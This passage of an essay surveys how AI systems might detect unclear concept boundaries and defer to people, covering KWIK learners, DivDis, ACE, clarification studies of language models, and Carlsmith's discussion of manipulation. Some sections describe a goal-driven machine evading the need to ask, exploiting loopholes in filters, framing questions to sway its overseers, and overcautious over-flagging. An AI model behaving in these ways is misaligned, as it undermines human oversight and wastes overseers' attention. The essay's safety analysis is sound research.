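where y₁ and y₂ are the known values, s is how similar the new action is to each of them, and t is how similar they are to each other. Suppose the known actions are worth −2 and −1, s is 0.6 and t is 0.5. The estimate is −1.2, so the agent expects the new action to be bad. If the agent wrongly thinks that s is 0.1, its estimate rises to −0.2 and the action looks almost harmless. If it makes an equally large mistake about t and thinks that it is 0, its estimate is −1.8, which is a smaller error. The experiments with human ratings showed the same pattern. An agent can therefore understand how familiar cases relate to one another and still go wrong because it misjudges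 how a new case relates to them.

These experiments are several years old and used models far behind current ones. Larger models tend to rate words more as people do, so current models might do better on the same tests, but they would still be learning from averages. In the study of ten values, Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings of 20 people, all English-speaking internet users in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 100. If half of them rate an action 0 and half rate it 100, the average is 50, the same as for an action that everyone considers neutral. Even an agent that learned these averages perfectly could not tell that people were sharply divided about the first action and indifferent to the second.

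## Can a machine notice a boundary case and ask?

A machine that could tell when a case was unclear might not need to draw the boundary where people do. It could decide the clear cases itself and hand the rest to people, which is called *deferral*. In the hospital, it would classify ordinary patients as living or dead and call a doctor for the patient on the ventilator, but it is difficult for a machine to recognize which cases it should hand over.

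### Accepting only what resembles the examples

A *conservative concept* accepts only things close to known examples, as the narrow burrito category did. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, show that such a concept can also be too narrow. They imagine a machine that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and must make another. If only those 10,000 count as screwdrivers, the machine reports that it can't make one, because it can't copy any of them exactly. Taylor and colleagues want a concept that allows new screwdrivers but not tiny ones that are merely cheaper to make, and they say it isn't yet clear what a reasonable conservative concept would be.

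Arbital suggests combining this with deferral. A machine could plan freely, then show the user any step that differs from the usual ways of doing the job. If it proposed to assemble a burrito with a nanomachine instead of cooking ingredients from a shop, the user would check that step before the machine carried it out. As with other filters, a powerful search could find loopholes in what counts as usual.

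How close a case is to the examples also depends on which features the machine compares. A machine that compared patients by appearance would treat a brain-dead patient on a ventilator as an ordinary case, but it might call a doctor for a conscious patient with a rare skin disease, even though everyone agrees that patient is alive.

### Asking when the rules disagree

*Inductive ambiguity identification* looks for cases where rules that fit the examples give different answers. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an old parable about a network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because it was sorting the pictures by brightness. Every Soviet tank had been photographed on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy day. A better learner would have noticed that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days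 and asked how to classify one.

A "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far. It answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise, it asks a person and drops the rules that gave the wrong answer. The table shows this method applied to the four one-feature rules for "alive".

| Next case | Rules that say alive | Rules that say dead | What the learner does |
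|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | Heartbeat, brain, body, memory | None | Answers "alive" |
| Patient on the ventilator | Heartbeat, body | Brain, memory | Asks, hears "dead", drops heartbeat and body |
| Patient with total amnesia | Brain | Memory | Asks, hears "alive", drops memory |
| Upload | Brain | None | Answers "alive" |

Every question eliminates at least one rule, so this learner can ask at most three. A learner that considered all 16,384 categories would have to ask about each of the 14 profiles it hadn't seen. With ten features, it would have to ask about 1,022.

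KWIK's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that it avoids mistakes only if the right rule is on its list. Suppose the people answering think a living person needs both brain function and a biological body, a rule that isn't on the list. Their answers about the first three cases fit the brain rule perfectly, so the learner classifies the upload as alive without asking (if the upload's processing counts as brain function). Taylor and colleagues add that efficient versions existed only for simple sets of rules, and that a version designed to handle a missing rule could need an enormous number of answers.

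A machine can also ask many questions and miss the one that matters. In Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a classifier that has learned to identify tank pictures by brightness shows its user random pixels at intermediate light levels. The baffled user says none of them are tanks, so the machine concludes that tank pictures must be very bright. Its brightness cutoff is now more exact, but it hasn't noticed that there was another rule to consider. A hospital machine could likewise ask how faint a pulse can be in a living patient and never ask whether a pulse is the right test of being alive.

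### Training classifiers to disagree

Engineers can't list every rule that a neural network might learn, but they can train a network to learn more than one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for this, DivDis, and explains it with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could sort all of these correctly by animal or by background. Training several networks separately doesn't reliably produce both rules, because each network tends to learn the same simple feature.

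DivDis works in three steps:

1. A single network with two outputs learns to label the training pictures correctly with both.
2. The researchers add unlabelled pictures in which animal and background no longer always match. They train the two outputs so that knowing one tells you as little as possible about the other. Rewarding opposite answers wouldn't be enough, since one output could just reverse the other while using the same feature.
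3. A person labels a few of the pictures on which the outputs differ most, and the researchers keep the output that gets more of them right.

In one test, every waterbird in the training pictures appeared against water and every land bird against land. The researchers measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two separately trained networks. With four labelled pictures of the new kind, it also beat two other methods that used 128.

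DivDis works best when the two rules are unrelated in the new pictures, which typically means they disagree about half of them. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption. In its method, ACE, people set a minimum rate of disagreement. Training then makes the classifiers disagree more confidently on the cases where they already differ most, without pushing them to disagree on the rest.

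ACE generally did better than DivDis when that minimum was correct and close to the true rate. A version that assumed disagreement on at least half the cases did badly when the true rate was lower. In the hospital, if one patient in 10,000 is on a ventilator with no brain function and engineers set the minimum at 10%, ACE will push its classifiers to disagree on 1,000 of those 10,000 patients, 999 of them ordinary. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the rate from the data, but call their threshold somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that classifiers may learn to disagree over features unrelated to the intended concept.

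Both methods need unlabelled examples of the unusual cases. No hospital had records of brain-dead patients with beating hearts before it had ventilators, and nobody has records of human uploads. Engineers could use imagined cases instead, but they would first have to think of the right ones.

Where these methods work, engineers can keep all the classifiers and ask a person whenever the classifiers disagree. Agreement among classifiers is reassuring only if something has pushed them towards different rules, since separately trained models can share a bias.

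### Do language models ask?

Language models can ask for clarification, but the ones that researchers have tested seldom do. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

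Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but their clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers people rate as useful, which gives models little reason to reveal doubt. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones, so the gap may have narrowed since. Other work suggests that training affects the gap. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models do badly on unanswerable questions, while *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning helps.

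*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together rarely asked each other what an ambiguous phrase referred to. They preferred to guess and carry on, whereas a language model sometimes asked. Guessing is sensible when a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds, but not when the mistake can't be undone, as can happen in surgery.

These tests also set an easier standard than the hospital would. *AbstentionBench* counts a response to an unclear request as appropriate if it asks for clarification or offers a balanced statement of several perspectives. A chatbot can explain both sides of the dispute over brain death, but a machine that controls a ventilator has to leave it on or turn it off. Asking for clarification can establish which film a user meant, but no missing detail of that kind would settle whether the patient is alive.

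Refusals can also depend on how a question is worded. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested nine models for bias with questions about people from different demographic groups. Seven of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions that stated the group directly. Google's small Gemma 2 model abstained on 99.2% of one type of direct question, but on only 3.4% when the group appeared as the answer to an easy puzzle. The group was the same in both versions, so the model seems to have reacted to the wording. The questions had fixed answer options and weren't designed to be morally contested, so the seven models' low rates don't show that they would answer a hard moral question instead of abstaining.

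For deferral to work on contested cases, a machine's uncertainty has to rise where people disagree. The evidence that it does is limited and mostly discouraging. Models' uncertainty about emotions in a text correlated only weakly with people's disagreement, and the kidney models that learned to flip a coin mostly did so in the wrong cases. Training several classifiers on disputed labels isn't a simple fix either. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compared training that preserves disagreement among classifiers with training that suppresses it, and found that the better choice depended on how the human labellers disagreed.

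### Armstrong's missing ability

Armstrong has recently argued that current AI systems lack *value generalisation*, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations new to both people and the system. He divides this ability into three steps: recognising that a situation is new in a way that bears on values, working out which concepts are relevant, and weighing those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are already good at the weighing, but this helps only if they have picked the right concepts. The first step is harder than detecting novelty, because nearly every situation is new in some respect.

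Armstrong tried an example on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. Armstrong's version described someone gripping "one of his fellows" by the neck and arguing that this fellow was too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude replied that the fellow was human. It mentioned Diogenes' chicken but didn't ask whether the fellow might be a chicken too. Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading, and says he made it so deliberately because machines will have to cope with misleading descriptions.

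He doubts that larger models or more training examples will reliably give a machine this ability. A machine can test its factual concepts against the world and discard those that don't help it predict, but it can't test its values that way. It mustn't drop "human" from its values just because it has learned to model the world atom by atom.

One misleading prompt is weak evidence that an ability is missing, and Armstrong, who is seeking funding to build that ability, has an interest in concluding that it is. Su and Cardie's results suggest that part of the problem is failing to use the ability, since their models often recognised ambiguity when asked about it but ignored it when answering. But nobody will be there to prompt a machine in a situation that nobody foresaw. Armstrong's proposal would be useful even if only its first step worked, because a machine that recognised such a situation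 could stop.

### "Unclear" has a boundary too

A machine could score patients from 0 to 1, call anyone above 0.7 alive and anyone below 0.3 dead, and ask about the rest. It would still have to separate the clear cases from the unclear ones, and people are no more consistent about what is *clearly* a fruit than about what is a fruit.

Widening the band helps when the vagueness is one of degree. If the machine asks a doctor about every score between 0.1 and 0.9, it will classify a patient at 0.91 without asking, but people would probably agree with the verdict. Widening the band doesn't help when the machine uses the wrong criterion. A machine that goes by the pulse gives a brain-dead patient a score near 1, which no sensible band would include. A machine can detect this problem only if it considers more than one criterion.

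A machine pursuing a goal may also look for ways around the need to ask. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's worry that a machine that must ask us whether an object is a paperclip before making more would run into boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". Carlsmith replies that concepts have to withstand only as much pressure as a machine puts on them. He also points out that recognising much of the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, takes no subtle philosophy.

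### What caution costs

A machine that asks too often can be nearly as useless as one that never asks. Su and Cardie found that many models wrongly called clear questions ambiguous. Suppose ten of a hospital's 10,000 patients are unclear cases, and its machine flags 70% of the unclear cases and half of the clear ones. It will call a doctor to seven unclear cases and 4,995 clear ones. Doctors who find nothing to decide in more than 99% of calls may start approving whatever the machine suggests. If the machine flagged only 1% of clear cases, there would be about 100 false alarms.

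A hospital can reduce the burden by letting the stakes decide. Asking is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong verdict × harm of a wrong verdict > cost of asking.

Suppose asking a question does one unit of harm and treating a living patient as dead does 10,000. The machine should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds one in 10,000. It should never ask about bookends if misfiling one does only one unit of harm, because asking would do at least as much harm as guessing. To apply this rule, the machine needs a realistic estimate of its own chance of error, which the tank classifier did not have.

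### When people can't answer, or answer differently

Sometimes there isn't time to ask, as when organs deteriorate while a committee meets. Leaving the ventilator on while the machine waits for an answer in effect does what the family wants in the meantime. That may still be the better default, because the hospital can turn the ventilator off later but can't undo a burial. People can also settle some questions in advance, for example by writing down their beliefs about death before they fall ill.

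In other cases, people may not understand the question. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence deciding whether an extremely complicated interaction involving a million bots counts as manipulating someone. The superintelligence might be unable to explain the situation to a human. He suggests first building safer systems for work that doesn't need such fine judgments, then using those systems to help people with the questions that do.

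If people understand the question and disagree, asking more of them can leave a learner with no rule at all. Suppose the KWIK learner asks a doctor about the patient on the ventilator and is told "dead". It drops the heartbeat and body rules. Then it asks the patient's mother, is told "alive", and drops the other two, although both people answered sincerely and consistently with their own views. The learner could keep separate rules for each person, but it would still need to know whose rule to apply to this patient. Under New Jersey's religious exemption, the patient's own beliefs determine which criterion doctors may use. A machine could follow such a procedure without deciding what death is, but only where people have agreed on one.

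### When the question decides the answer

Carlsmith's main example of a question that a machine may be unable to refer to people is whether something counts as manipulation. Brainwashing plainly does, but people have no settled view about cases such as emotional rhetoric. A highly capable AI system would meet hard cases constantly, because it could predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers can with customers. Carlsmith thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if such systems systematically manipulated humanity.

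Suppose the system has to ask a person whether a certain way of persuading someone is acceptable. It can predict that the person will say yes to one description of the plan and no to another, and both descriptions may be true. Its choice of description then determines the answer, so the system would be influencing the person before it had learned whether that kind of influence is acceptable.

People could limit this power by fixing the wording beforehand, or by requiring the system to ask several people and word the question in several ways. If a person's answer changed with the wording, we would at least know that they had no settled view. But the system would still choose what to include in each description, and fixed wording can't cover every plan. A second system could look for what the first left out, but its account could sway people too.

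Carlsmith doesn't think asking will be enough here. He wants developers to train systems on good examples of people extending concepts to new cases, study the results of the systems' own reflection, and develop tools for inspecting their reasoning. He considers manipulation more urgent than most hard questions because the systems that help people with the other questions may already be able to manipulate those people.
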